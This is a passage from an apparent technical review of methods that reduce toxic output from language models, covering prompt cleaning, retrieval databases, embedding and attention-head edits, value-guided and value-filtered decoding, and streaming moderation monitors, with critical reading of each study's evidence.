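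In an ablation, Shang and colleagues replaced their procedure for locating and editing toxic segments with ChatGPT. GPT-2 XL's toxicity probability was then 0.130 on random prompts and 0.306 on the most toxic ones. About 90% of the original reduction remained, so locating the toxic words precisely seems to matter only a little. But ChatGPT was still cleaning the prompts, so the ablation doesn't show how much clean prompts contribute. Measuring that would require training a Detoxifier without any cleaned prompts, and also measuring the toxicity of the language model's responses to cleaned prompts with no Detoxifier.

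MAAD's text also had lower perplexity than that of the original models, 26 compared with 33 for GPT-2 XL on random prompts. Some of this difference comes from the cutoff rule, since perplexity was 29 without it. More of it may come from the choice of model used to measure perplexity, since this was Llama 2 7B and the Detoxifier is also a Llama model. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, found that text from three models had 23% to 58% higher perplexity when measured with a model from another family instead of a larger model from the same family.

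Shang and colleagues didn't include CMD among the ten methods they compared with MAAD, and the published figures come from tests too different to rank the two. Without detoxification, GPT-2 XL had a toxicity probability of 31% on the full test set used for CMD and 58% on the random prompts used for MAAD.

### Changing the text that a model retrieves

A model's context can also include text that neither the user nor the model wrote. RETRO, a language model, splits text into chunks of 64 tokens. It uses the latest chunk to look up similar passages in a database, then draws on those passages to write the next chunk. Changing the database therefore changes the context without changing the prompt or the model's weights.

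Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023), in *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?*, tested this with a RETRO model of about 1.5 billion parameters. They compared it with a GPT model of similar size trained on the same data without retrieval.

| Model and database | Toxicity probability, all prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
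|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, no retrieval | 37% | 74% | 27% |
| RETRO, training data | 39–40% | 76–77% | 29–30% |
| RETRO, Wikipedia | 35% | 71–73% | 25–26% |

The passages retrieved from the training data had an average toxicity of 0.177, compared with 0.132 for those from Wikipedia, so cleaner retrieved text went with cleaner output. Since the prompts and the model were the same, the database must have caused the difference in output. The effect is modest, at four or five percentage points. Wikipedia also differs from general web text in subject and tone, so the change may not come from lower toxicity alone.

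Wang and colleagues suggest that toxic prompts retrieve toxic passages, which then amplify the toxicity of the output. They report that retrieval from the training data raised toxicity more after toxic prompts than after non-toxic ones. However, expected maximum toxicity rose by only 0.02 after toxic prompts, compared with 0.01 after non-toxic ones, and toxicity probability rose by two to three points in both groups. This is weak support for amplification. Retrieval could still give toxicity another way to accumulate in long texts, because the model's own output becomes the query for the next search.

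Wang and colleagues had the system retrieve the five or ten closest passages and keep the two least toxic, but the results hardly differed from using the closest two. They suspect that passages further down the list are less relevant, so the model attends to them less.

### Changing the numbers behind the words

Before processing a prompt, a language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Saglam and Kalogerias's method, TIDE, changes these numbers while the model is in use and leaves the words as they are. It treats the toxicity of the continuation as a function Φ(X) of the prompt's embeddings X and looks for small changes to X that reduce Φ(X).

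The ideal direction would come from the gradient, which shows how the score responds to every number in X. An outside classifier returns only a score, so TIDE estimates the gradient by trial and error:

g = (1/N) × Σᵢ [Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)] / μ × Uᵢ

Each Uᵢ is a random nudge to all the embeddings, μ sets its size, and N is 8 or 16. The estimate g leans towards nudges that raise toxicity and away from those that lower it. TIDE then moves the embeddings a fixed distance in the opposite direction from g and generates a new continuation. It stops once the continuation scores below 0.5, or after ten rounds. A limit on the angle between the old and new embeddings keeps them from drifting too far.

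Saglam and Kalogerias tested four base models on the 1,199 "challenging" prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. They drew three continuations per prompt at a temperature of 0.1, so their toxicity probabilities are not comparable with those from 25 samples at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Toxicity probability, before | Toxicity probability, after | Perplexity, before | Perplexity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
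| GPT-2 Large | 63.9% | 0.3% | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.8% | 0.2% | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 29.5% | 0.3% | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% | 6.0% | 3.5 | 5.2 |

Translating the altered embeddings back into tokens always gave the original prompt. A small shift in the embeddings can therefore make the continuation much less toxic without changing the prompt's words. Because the toxic words remain in place, we can learn little from TIDE about their effect.

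The near-zero figures are less impressive than they look because TIDE keeps trying until the Perspective API returns a score below 0.5, and the same API then judges the result. At a temperature of 1 and with 25 continuations per prompt, toxicity probability for GPT-2 Large fell from 99.1% to zero. If every continuation had the same chance of being toxic, 99.1% would correspond to about 17% per continuation, so generating a new one whenever the score was too high would usually work within a try or two. Saglam and Kalogerias don't compare TIDE with this kind of resampling. Resampling would probably do worse at a temperature of 0.1, because repeated samples are nearly identical.

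When the low-temperature results were rescored with the open classifier Detoxify, TIDE still had lower toxicity than RAD, a method that steers each token with a reward model, at roughly matched perplexity. For GPT-2 Large, though, TIDE's average maximum toxicity was only 0.007 lower than RAD's under Detoxify, compared with 0.053 lower under Perspective. For Qwen3, the difference was large under both classifiers.

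TIDE is also slow. It requires 9 or 17 trial continuations per round and averaged 3 to 9 seconds per prompt, compared with about one second for RAD.

### Objections to editing prompts

The dependence on one scorer, whose mistakes a model can learn, is most serious for CMD. Perspective labels the data that trains the toxicity detector, helps filter the cleaned prompts, picks the target continuations and scores the trained model. Tang and colleagues asked human judges to compare outputs on toxicity, among other qualities, but the published results cover only coherence and consistency. The Detoxify check on TIDE suggests that large reductions can remain when a different classifier measures toxicity. This is only partly reassuring, because Detoxify uses Jigsaw's notion of toxicity and the check didn't test CMD.

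Editing the prompt can also remove meaning the user intended. If a league official asks a model to continue a disciplinary report that begins "The coach called the referee a clueless clown", the insult is what the report is meant to record, and replacing it with "a cautious man" would falsify the record. Tang and colleagues argue that refusing to answer would be unhelpful in mediation. Editing can cause problems there too, because a mediator needs help with a hostile message, and a model that has quietly softened the message may misjudge the conflict.

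Both cleaning methods require the edited prompt to stay similar in meaning to the original, but similarity scores are a weak safeguard because an edit can change the one word that matters and leave the rest intact. Even one of the worked examples that Tang and colleagues wrote to show models how to clean a prompt gets the meaning wrong, turning a clause about things hitting the fan into a statement about "the fan insects". In another case, the paraphrasing pipeline changed a prompt about the misdeeds of people with Wikipedia pages into one about the work of the pages themselves, and the model's continuation insulted the rest of Wikipedia.

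Keeping the original prompt available would reduce the risk. CMD leaves it in the prefix, and MAAD's Detoxifier receives it along with the first response. It is unclear whether the models still use the original prompt properly. None of these studies tested prompts where the right answer has to discuss or repeat an insult from the prompt, and a toxicity classifier would penalise a correct answer to such a prompt.

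Cleaning also does little for non-toxic prompts that still lead to toxic text, because they contain nothing obvious to remove.

Most of the models in these experiments are old. The TIDE tests included the newer Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models, but only in base versions, which Saglam and Kalogerias chose because they are more likely to produce toxic text. The experiments may still be relevant because current models also generate text from left to right, and CMD greatly reduced toxicity in an instruction-tuned Mistral model. But a current assistant often stays polite after a hostile message even if the prompt hasn't been cleaned. Cleaning the prompt would then prevent less toxicity, with the same risk of losing the user's meaning.

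## How the network carries toxicity forward from the prefix

Editing a prompt changes the model's input, and TIDE changes the numbers that represent that input. Other experiments leave the prefix unchanged and alter the network's intermediate computations. These experiments test more directly how a hostile word early in a text affects which word the model chooses next.

### How earlier tokens reach the next prediction

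Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. A transformer keeps an internal state, a list of numbers, for each token in the prefix. The state starts as the token's embedding, and each layer adds something to it. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by comparing that token's stored vector with the state at the final position. It then converts the scores into next-token probabilities.

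Much of the processing in a layer treats each position separately. Only the attention heads move information between positions. Each head gives every position up to the current one a weight, and the weights sum to 1. For the current position N, the head computes

v = Σ aᵢ × xᵢW, summed over positions i from 1 to N,

where xᵢ is the state at position i, aᵢ is its weight, and W is a learned matrix that selects what to copy. The layer then adds the outputs of its heads, after one more matrix multiplication, to the state at position N.

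In the coach example, the scores for the word after "called the referee a" come from the state at "a". The word "a" is not hostile, so whatever makes "clueless" a likely next word must have reached that position through attention. This follows from the network's design. Experiments can show which heads and layers matter and what they pass on.

### Making a model more toxic to find out what to undo

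Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal*, have the model process the text so far twice before each new token, once after a negative prefix such as "The following text is harmful:" and once after a positive one. For every attention head, they subtract the output at the last token in the positive version from the output in the negative version. The difference, Δv, is that head's contribution to making the text more toxic. The model then processes the original text without either prefix, and each head's output v moves the other way:

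v_new = v − (1 + ‖Δv‖)^0.4 × (1 + max(0, cos(v, v⁻)))^0.6 × Δv

Here ‖Δv‖ is the length of the difference, and v⁻ is the head's output at the end of the negative prefix. The edit is therefore stronger in heads that respond more to the negative prefix. For example, if ‖Δv‖ is 1 and the cosine is 0.5, the method subtracts 1.68 times Δv. It then rescales the result so that the layer's output keeps its original overall size.

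The edit changes only the state at the last position, because changing the states of earlier tokens would make the continuation less relevant to its context. The toxic words stay in the prefix, and the edit changes only the information from them that is held at the current position.

On GPT-2 Large, toxicity probability fell from 84.2% to 62.5% after toxic prompts and from 38.2% to 17.5% after non-toxic ones. Perplexity rose from 11.9 to 13.8 after toxic prompts and from 11.3 to 13.1 after non-toxic ones. If every prompt in a group had the same risk, the edit would have roughly halved the share of toxic continuations, from about 7% to 4% after toxic prompts and from 1.9% to 0.8% after non-toxic ones. Leong and colleagues scored toxicity with a classifier they trained on other RealToxicityPrompts texts.

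Most of the reduction came from the middle and upper layers. Leong and colleagues traced one harmless-looking prompt, "Put your hand in my face and I'm going to", through the network, converting the hidden state at each layer into next-token probabilities as if that layer were the last. The combined probability of 14 violent verbs climbed to nearly 100% at layer 24 and ended above 20%. With the edit, it was close to zero from about layer 16. This is a single example, and the model never samples from these intermediate probabilities, but the pattern is consistent with the layer results.

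### Several kinds of toxicity at once

A fixed negative prefix can bring out only the kinds of toxicity that the model associates with the prefix's words. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models*, therefore have the model generate prefixes for each prompt. Their method, FGDILP, samples several continuations and asks the same model whether each one contains, for example, a threat or an insult. It scores the continuations by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", then uses the highest-scoring continuation for each of six types of toxicity as a negative prefix. The least toxic continuation becomes the positive prefix.

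This gives six difference vectors per layer. To combine them, FGDILP first keeps only the largest entries of each vector. Then, at each position, it checks whether the positive or negative entries across the six vectors have the greater total size, and keeps the largest entry with that sign. Yi and colleagues compared the two methods on GPT-2 Large after toxic prompts.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
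|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 0.762 | 85.8% | 13.0 |
| Toxification Reversal | 0.607 | 62.6% | 15.2 |
| FGDILP | 0.526 | 51.9% | 22.9 |

The extra reduction made the text clearly less fluent and also more repetitive. The six types probably don't matter much, either. In a separate test, FGDILP brought GPT-2 Large down from 91.0% to 52.2%. Using the six most toxic continuations regardless of type gave 52.5%, and picking six negative prefixes at random gave 58.0%. Most of the effect seems to come from a broad contrast between worse and better continuations.

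Yi and colleagues also tried 526 questions built from jailbreak templates, which people write to get around a model's safety training. For the chat version of Llama 2 7B, toxicity probability fell from 32.1% to 10.0%. But the share of exchanges that Llama Guard classed as unsafe, taking the question into account, rose slightly from 27.6% to 28.8%. The wording became milder while the answers apparently stayed about as harmful. Yi and colleagues argue that Llama Guard missed implicit toxicity in the original answers. For Vicuna 7B, another chat model, the unsafe share fell from 50.2% to 33.5%, though perplexity nearly tripled.

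### Which attention heads matter

Both methods edit every head. *CausalDetox* edits only a few, such as 36 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3 8B, and tests two ways of choosing them. The usual way is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish toxic sentences from harmless ones using a single head's output, and then edit the heads with the most accurate probes. However, a head can contain information about toxicity that doesn't affect the model's output. *REPO*, a paper on training methods, reports that probes still find harmful directions in models whose training has already made harmful continuations less likely.

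The alternative criterion is the probability of necessity and sufficiency:

PNS = P(toxic if the feature is present, and not toxic if it is absent)

Nobody can observe both cases for the same sentence, so *CausalDetox* estimates a lower bound. It fits a linear model that predicts whether a sentence is toxic from one head's output and 32 numbers that summarise what all the heads share, such as topic and style. The estimate uses recorded activations, without switching any head on or off, so interpreting it causally depends on the assumption that those 32 numbers capture everything shared. The paper explicitly makes no claim to full causal identification.

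The edit then shifts each chosen head's output by a fixed vector that points from the average toxic sentence to the average harmless one. The table gives average Detoxify scores and perplexities on prompts based on ToxiGen.

| Model | Toxicity, no edit | Toxicity, probe-chosen heads | Toxicity, PNS-chosen heads | Perplexity, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.250 | 0.208 | 0.183 | 13.0, 19.4, 13.0 |
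| Vicuna 7B | 0.178 | 0.164 | 0.139 | 12.2, 12.3, 13.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.159 | 0.133 | 0.121 | 9.4, 10.9, 10.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.256 | 0.173 | 0.152 | 9.5, 9.8, 10.3 |

Choosing heads by PNS gave lower toxicity for all four models on all three datasets, by 0.01 to 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale. The abstract's "5.34%" is the largest of these gaps. Two of the paper's own authors blindly rated 60 outputs per condition and judged 18.4% toxic with PNS-chosen heads, 20.3% with probe-chosen heads and 24.0% with no edit. The gap between the first two is about one output in 60. Steering barely helped the larger Vicuna 13B, whose toxicity started at 0.213 and ended between 0.204 and 0.215 depending on the settings. However, the table labels these runs with the name of the older steering method.

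A more informative test was to switch heads off. Switching off the top 36 heads chosen by PNS lowered Llama 3's toxicity from 0.250 to 0.209 and raised perplexity from 13.0 to 16.1. Switching off the top 36 chosen by the probe lowered toxicity only to 0.239 and raised perplexity to 30.5. This is decent evidence that PNS finds heads with more influence on toxic output. But five sixths of the toxicity remained without the PNS-chosen heads, so they can hardly be "necessary" for it in the ordinary sense. Other heads either pass on most of the toxicity or take over when these are missing.

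### Editing the final state

Two other methods change the state after the last layer. Later positions never receive this change, because each layer's attention uses the states that enter that layer. The change alters the scores for the next token and can affect the rest of the text only through the token that the model picks. These methods are therefore similar to SASA, the method in *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (2025), which uses the model's internal states to adjust token choice.

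Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Autoregressive Reward Guided Representation Editing*, call their method ARGRE. It starts with pairs of harmless and toxic responses to the same prompt and finds the main direction d in which their final states differ. It then fills in the path between the two:

h_λ = h₊ + λ/(n + 1) × [d · (h₋ − h₊)] × d, for λ = 1, …, n

The vector h₊ is the harmless state, h₋ is the toxic state, and n is the number of points between them. If the two states lie 8 units apart along d and n is 3, the points lie 2, 4 and 6 units from the harmless end. A small network learns to give a higher reward to the less toxic of two neighbouring points, so a few labelled pairs yield many training examples.

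During generation, ARGRE checks the reward of each new state. If the reward is below the average for harmless text, the method moves the state along d in proportion to the shortfall, then makes about five small adjustments that raise the reward further. Xiao and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) to a LLaMA model with 30 billion. They report that toxicity fell by up to 62.21%, with minimal loss of the models' other abilities, and that generation took 47.58% less time than with the leading method of this kind.

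Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, derive their directions from the model's own toxic output. They generate continuations for 2,000 toxic prompts and remove or mask one token at a time. If the toxicity score drops by more than a set amount, they label that token as toxic. For each toxic token, they calculate which change to the final state would most increase its probability, then extract the few directions these changes share. During generation, they remove a fraction of the state's component along those directions (half for Mistral 7B).

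| Model | Average toxicity, before | Average toxicity, after | Perplexity, before | Perplexity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.4% | 31.4% | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 39.3% | 25.9% | 9.0 | 12.2 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50.9% | 36.2% | 13.4 | 15.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 54.3% | 53.9% | 30.0 | 30.2 |

Perplexity here measures how well the edited model predicts Wikipedia text, so it is weak evidence of how fluent the detoxified continuations are. One of the printed examples ends by repeating "I'm a writer" three times.

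Singh and colleagues attribute the failure on GPT-2 Medium to the model's small size. Size can't be the whole explanation, because DeTox, which removes toxic directions from a model's weights, cut the same model's toxicity to 24.5%.

The mathematics suggests that this method works largely as a soft word filter. When the scores are a linear function of the state, as in the paper's own analysis, the change that most increases a token's probability is

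w_y − Σ P(z) × w_z, summed over all tokens z,

where w_y is the stored vector for the toxic token y. The shared directions therefore mostly describe what the vectors for swearwords and insults have in common. Removing them makes those words less likely, whatever in the prefix had made them likely. One of the printed examples fits this reading, since the edited model completes "she's full" with "of it" and leaves out the swearword.

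### Toxicity, topic or tone?

All five methods show that changing a model's internal states changes how toxic its output is. Showing that the changed part of the state represents only toxicity is much harder, because toxic and harmless texts also differ in other ways. ARGRE's harmless examples come from Wikipedia, and its toxic ones come from a model that another method had steered towards toxicity. The direction between them could partly reflect the difference between encyclopaedic and casual writing. Similarly, a prefix announcing harmful text may change the output's subject as well as its toxicity.

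*CausalDetox* controls for topic better, since its pairs are paraphrases of the same sentence. Its vectors also transfer between datasets. Vectors from ToxiGen's statements about minority groups lowered Llama 3's toxicity on ParaDetox, a set of toxic sentences with human-written rewrites, from 0.475 to 0.363, while vectors from ParaDetox itself lowered it to 0.364. Vectors tied to one topic would be unlikely to transfer this well. The pairs don't control for tone, however, because the harmless paraphrases are also the polite ones.

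The edits also affect abilities unrelated to toxicity. With 36 heads edited, Llama 3's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 51.4% to 46.7%.

One control in *CausalDetox* is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that matching the meanings of the toxic and harmless sentences is essential. Randomly re-pairing the sentences before calculating the steering vector removed almost all of the benefit (0.248, compared with 0.250 for no edit and 0.173 for the correct pairs). This result is puzzling because the formula given for the control is a plain average of differences, which doesn't change when the same sentences are re-paired. The main method weights sentences by their similarity to the input, which may explain part of the gap.

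A stricter test would use prefixes that are angry but not abusive, such as "The coach was furious and demanded a replay". An edit that targets toxicity should leave the continuation about as angry as before, while one that targets tone would make it less angry.

### Whether the effect lasts

Leong and colleagues generated at most 20 tokens per continuation, and Singh and colleagues scored 20, so their results don't show what happens over several hundred tokens. The edits apply at every token and could in principle work indefinitely. In Toxification Reversal, though, the two prefixes become a smaller share of the text as it grows. If the heads give them less weight, the difference between the two versions would shrink and the edit would weaken.

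Longer outputs would also allow a direct test of accumulation. Researchers could apply an edit for the first 20 tokens, switch it off, and generate another 200. If the later text were less toxic than the same portion of unedited runs from the same prompt, the cleaner beginning would be the cause. If toxicity returned to its usual level, the edit would have been suppressing toxic words one at a time, and the model's own first words would matter less than the prompt.

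## Predicting risk from unfinished text to steer or stop generation

Some methods change only the choice of the next token, not the prompt or the network's internal states. To intervene before toxic text appears, they need to estimate the prefix risk, the probability that the finished text will be toxic given the text so far. With a good estimate, a system can make risky tokens less likely or stop generation early.

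### Learning the risk from finished texts

People can judge whether a finished text is toxic, but they can't easily put a probability on half a sentence. Researchers therefore sample many completions from the model, have a classifier judge each finished text, and train a scorer to predict that verdict from every prefix of the text. Yang and Klein introduced this approach in 2021 with a method called FUDGE. In the version that Mudgal and colleagues analyse, the scorer minimises

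½ × Σ (Vₜ − r)², summed over all steps t of the text,

where Vₜ is the scorer's prediction after t tokens and r is the verdict on the finished text. For toxicity, r can be 1 for a harmless text and 0 for a toxic one.

This gives every prefix of a text the same label, so a harmless opening is labelled toxic if the text ends in an insult. Similar openings also occur in texts that end harmlessly, and the prediction that minimises squared error is the average label. If 100 sampled texts begin with "The final whistle blew, and the coach called" and 45 of them turn out toxic, the best prediction is V = 0.55, a risk of 45%. Long prefixes rarely occur twice, so the scorer has to generalise from similar ones.

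Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, this training approaches the same solution as training on the true probabilities. The completions must come from the model that the scorer will steer, because a scorer trained on other writers' completions would learn how often those writers' text becomes toxic.

The paper's own variant, CD-Q, can learn from a fixed collection of texts, even if the language model didn't write them. It uses the verdict on the finished text only as the target for the last step. At every earlier step, the target is the scorer's average prediction over all possible next tokens, weighted by the language model's probabilities. This trains the scorer to follow the rule that the current risk equals the average risk after the next token.

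### The steering rule

Suppose that the model gives the candidate token z a probability of p(z), and the scorer predicts a probability V(z) of a harmless ending if the model picks z and then continues as usual. Steering replaces p with new probabilities π that favour high values of V but stay close to p. Mudgal and colleagues choose the π that maximises

J(π) = λ × Σ π(z) V(z) − Σ π(z) log(π(z)/p(z)).

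The first sum is the expected value after the next token. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from p. A larger λ lets π move further from p.

The solution is to multiply each token's probability by an exponential of its value:

π*(z) = p(z) × exp(λV(z)) / Z,

where Z is the total that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To check this, rearrange the formula as λV(z) = log(π*(z)/p(z)) + log Z and substitute it into J. The terms in p cancel, leaving

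J(π) = log Z − Σ π(z) log(π(z)/π*(z)).

The remaining sum is the divergence between π and π*. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal, so π* is the unique maximizer. Since V(z) = 1 − R(z), where R(z) is the risk, multiplying by exp(−λR(z)) gives the same result.

In this example, only three tokens can follow the hostile prefix "The final whistle blew, and the coach called the referee a". The probabilities and risks in the table are invented.

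| Next token | Risk | Unsteered | λ = 2 | λ = 5 | Multiplied by V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clueless | 97% | 50% | 28% | 4% | 7% |
| biased | 85% | 35% | 25% | 5% | 26% |
| taxi | 10% | 15% | 47% | 91% | 67% |
| Average risk after this token | | 80% | 53% | 17% | 36% |

For "clueless" at λ = 5, the unscaled weight is 0.50 × exp(−4.85), or 0.0039. The weights for "biased" and "taxi" are 0.0050 and 0.0910. Dividing each by their total of 0.0999 gives the probabilities in the table. The steered model has the coach call the referee a taxi about 91% of the time. This continuation is harmless, but it was not the most likely one before steering. Steering can reduce fluency in this way because most natural continuations of a prefix like this one are hostile.

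The last column multiplies each probability by V itself, as Bayes' rule requires for sampling the model's text on the condition that it ends harmlessly. The average risk of 36% assumes that steering stops after this token. If steering continued to the end with exact values of V, no text would be toxic. The result would be the same as generating whole texts and discarding the toxic ones, but without generating texts only to discard them. Real scorers make mistakes, which limit how closely a method can match this result.

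Mudgal and colleagues also describe a procedure that takes less computation. It samples several blocks of tokens, keeps the block with the highest predicted value and continues from there. With up to ten times fewer samples, it matched the reward from generating many complete answers and choosing the best. They tested their methods on a small PaLM 2 model with rewards for length, helpfulness and harmlessness, and summary quality. These results support the general approach but don't show how much it lowers toxicity scores.

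### From judging the text so far to adding up its futures

The best-known early steering methods for toxicity compare how likely words are in clean and toxic text, rather than predicting the outcome directly. GeDi (2020) uses a small model that writes clean or toxic text depending on a label. It compares probabilities under the two labels to estimate how likely the text so far, plus each candidate token, is to be clean. DExperts (2021) uses two small models, one trained on clean text and the other on toxic text. It multiplies the main model's probability for each token, p(z), by (p₊(z)/p₋(z))^α, where p₊ is the clean model's probability, p₋ is the toxic model's, and α sets the strength. If the clean model gives "clueless" a probability of 0.1 and the toxic model gives it 0.4, an α of 2 cuts its weight to a sixteenth. These methods can anticipate an insult only to the extent that the words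 leading up to it are more common in toxic text.

SASA, the 2025 method that uses the model's own internal states, has the same exponential form as the steering rule, but it replaces V with a distance. It measures how far the internal representation of the text, with the candidate token added, is from a boundary that separates toxic from harmless text, so it doesn't need separate guide models. However, this distance describes the text so far, and it corresponds to prefix risk only if the internal states already reflect what is likely to follow.

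Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, add up the possible futures explicitly. The number of continuations grows exponentially with length, so a transformer can't score them all. Their method, Learning to Look Ahead (LTLA), uses a hidden Markov model as a stand-in. This older kind of language model moves between a fixed number of hidden states, typically 4,096 here, and each state produces words and leads to other states with fixed probabilities. Everything about the future depends on the current state, so the sum over all continuations reduces to

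P(harmless ending | prefix) = Σ P(s | prefix) × P(harmless ending | s), summed over all states s.

For example, suppose there are only two states, with a 60% risk of a toxic ending from the first and a 1% risk from the second. If the first state has a probability of 0.2 given the prefix, the overall risk is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 12.8%. The system can calculate the risks from each state in advance and reuse them at every step.

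Ordinary hidden Markov models retain little of the prefix. In one example, changing "coach" to "employee" in a sentence about a firing barely altered the predicted next words. LTLA therefore uses the language model's internal state to estimate the probabilities of the hidden states. Even so, information about the prefix has to pass through one of 4,096 states, which limits it to 12 bits. The toxicity classifier is log-linear and treats tokens separately, so it should anticipate swearwords better than insults made of ordinary words.

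Yidou-Weng and colleagues report these results for GPT-2 Large on RealToxicityPrompts. Cost is generation time relative to the unmodified model.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 0.385 | 0.254 | 25.6 | 1 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.0 | 2–3 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 | 2–3 |
| FUDGE | 0.302 | 0.371 | 13.0 | – |
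| Standard hidden Markov model | 0.163 | 0.016 | 29.8 | – |
| LTLA | 0.152 | 0.015 | 29.8 | 1.14 |

The older methods' results may not be comparable with the rest. The same comparison gives PPLM, another early detoxification method, a toxicity probability of 0.518, twice that of GPT-2 with no detoxification. The older figures probably come from earlier papers and an earlier version of the Perspective API that gave higher toxicity scores, in which case the table understates what GeDi and DExperts achieved. FUDGE's low perplexity, on the other hand, may overstate its quality. Its text was less varied than that of the other methods, and Yidou-Weng and colleagues suggest that such low perplexity comes from falling back on a few safe phrases.

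The standard hidden Markov model already lowers toxicity probability from 0.254 to 0.016, and LTLA, which uses the prefix better, lowers it by only another 0.001. LTLA does predict continuations better, with perplexity about 10% to 15% lower across the whole continuation and 60% lower for the next token. But for reducing toxicity on this test, a rough forecast seems nearly as useful as a better one, perhaps because the classifier mostly detects individual words, which even a crude model can anticipate.

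Yidou-Weng and colleagues also tested LTLA on continuations of 1,000 tokens instead of the usual 20, with LTLA looking 128 tokens ahead at each step. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.369 to 0.156, and what they call average toxicity fell from 0.226 to 0.006. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they use "average toxicity" for figures that the full results list as toxicity probabilities. Perplexity was essentially unchanged (13.7 in both cases), and the text was only slightly less varied.

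This is one of the few tests of whether detoxification lasts, and the result is encouraging. But each continuation got a single score, which doesn't show whether the last 200 tokens were more toxic than the first 200. If the Perspective API scored each text in a single request, its 501-character limit would cover only the first hundred or so tokens. The test also covered only one old base model.

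The gains were smaller on a more recent, instruction-tuned model. When Qwen2-VL described images from a collection of hateful memes, LTLA lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.249 to 0.188, while asking for non-toxic descriptions lowered it to 0.224. Perplexity rose from 2.4 to 3.6.

### Steering only when the risk is high

The exponential rule changes the probabilities at every step, even in texts that would have ended harmlessly. Einbinder and colleagues' value-filtered decoding changes them only when a token's predicted value falls below a threshold c. It draws a batch of candidate tokens from the model and accepts the first one with a value of at least c. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest value.

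The two methods differ at the start of the coach sentence. The model writes "called" 4% of the time, and the risk after that word is 45%. The exponential rule with λ = 5 reduces the 4% to 0.5%, even though more than half of the sentences containing "called" would have ended harmlessly. A filter with c = 0.5 leaves it at 4%, because the value of "called" is 0.55, which is above the threshold. The filter intervenes two words later, at "called the referee", where the risk reaches 60%, and would never be triggered by a sentence in which the coach calls the *players* over.

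The guarantee behind the method is the bound on false alarms from Ville's inequality, which here limits how often the filter disturbs a text that would have been safe. If every prompt has the same probability P of a safe ending, the bound is

c/(1 − c) × (1 − P)/P.

For a starting risk of 3%, the bound rises from 3.1% at c = 0.5 to 28% at c = 0.9. At c = 0.9, the filter blocks any token that takes the risk above 10%. The bound applies to the true values, but a learned scorer makes errors. Einbinder and colleagues therefore set the threshold using held-out responses known to be safe, so that the filter disturbs at most a chosen share of them.

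The experiments on value-filtered decoding used instruction-tuned Mistral and Llama models, a Gemma 4 model, and three datasets about general harm. The scorer was a small network that took the model's hidden states as input. Other steering methods using the same scorer changed the answers more and made originally safe answers less helpful and less safe. Value-filtered decoding caused no significant loss of helpfulness or safety on those answers, did about as well as the other methods on unsafe ones, and used a similar amount of computation. The measured share of safe answers that it changed closely followed the chosen limit.

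However, the method's selectivity depends on that limit, and some of the strongest results come from loose limits. This table gives the share of answers judged harmless in a test where both methods used the same scorer.

| Dataset | No steering | Controlled Decoding | Value-filtered decoding | Limit on disturbed safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% | 85% |
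| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 65% |

The filter may disturb 85% of safe answers, which is a high rate, although a disturbance can be as small as one replaced word. The comparison also used Controlled Decoding at λ = 0.2, which gives a perfectly safe token only 22% more weight than a certainly unsafe one, so its small gains are unsurprising. Einbinder and colleagues chose these settings to test how well each method tolerates errors in the scorer. When they added random noise to the predictions, value-filtered decoding remained safer in 14 of 15 comparisons. Noise can change the filter's decision only for tokens near the threshold, but it alters every weight in the exponential rule.

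Selective steering therefore seems to spare harmless text at strict settings, but it lets more harm through. The evidence for toxicity is indirect because the three datasets cover many kinds of harm. The same Llama model also labelled the scorer's training data and judged the final answers, so the scorer may have learned the judge's mistakes.

### Monitors that read along

Chat services usually show an answer while the model is still writing it. A moderation system that waits for the complete text either delays the answer or lets the user read harmful material before removing it. A streaming monitor checks the text as it appears and can stop generation midway. It only has to evaluate the text so far, not the thousands of candidate tokens that a steering method evaluates.

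Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, built the Streaming Content Monitor, which scores each new token using the prompt and the text so far and stops the answer once it has flagged k tokens. They chose k between 1 and 10 using separate validation data. To train the monitor, they collected 29,000 prompts and answers, had a language model mark the harmful sentences, and labelled every noun, verb and adjective in those sentences as harmful.

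The table compares it with ordinary detectors trained on whole answers. The scores are F1, which combines the share of harmful answers a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. They are averaged over harmful and harmless answers, and the maximum is 100.

| Model size | Ordinary detector, whole answer | Ordinary detector, unfinished answer | Streaming Content Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
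| 0.5 billion parameters | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

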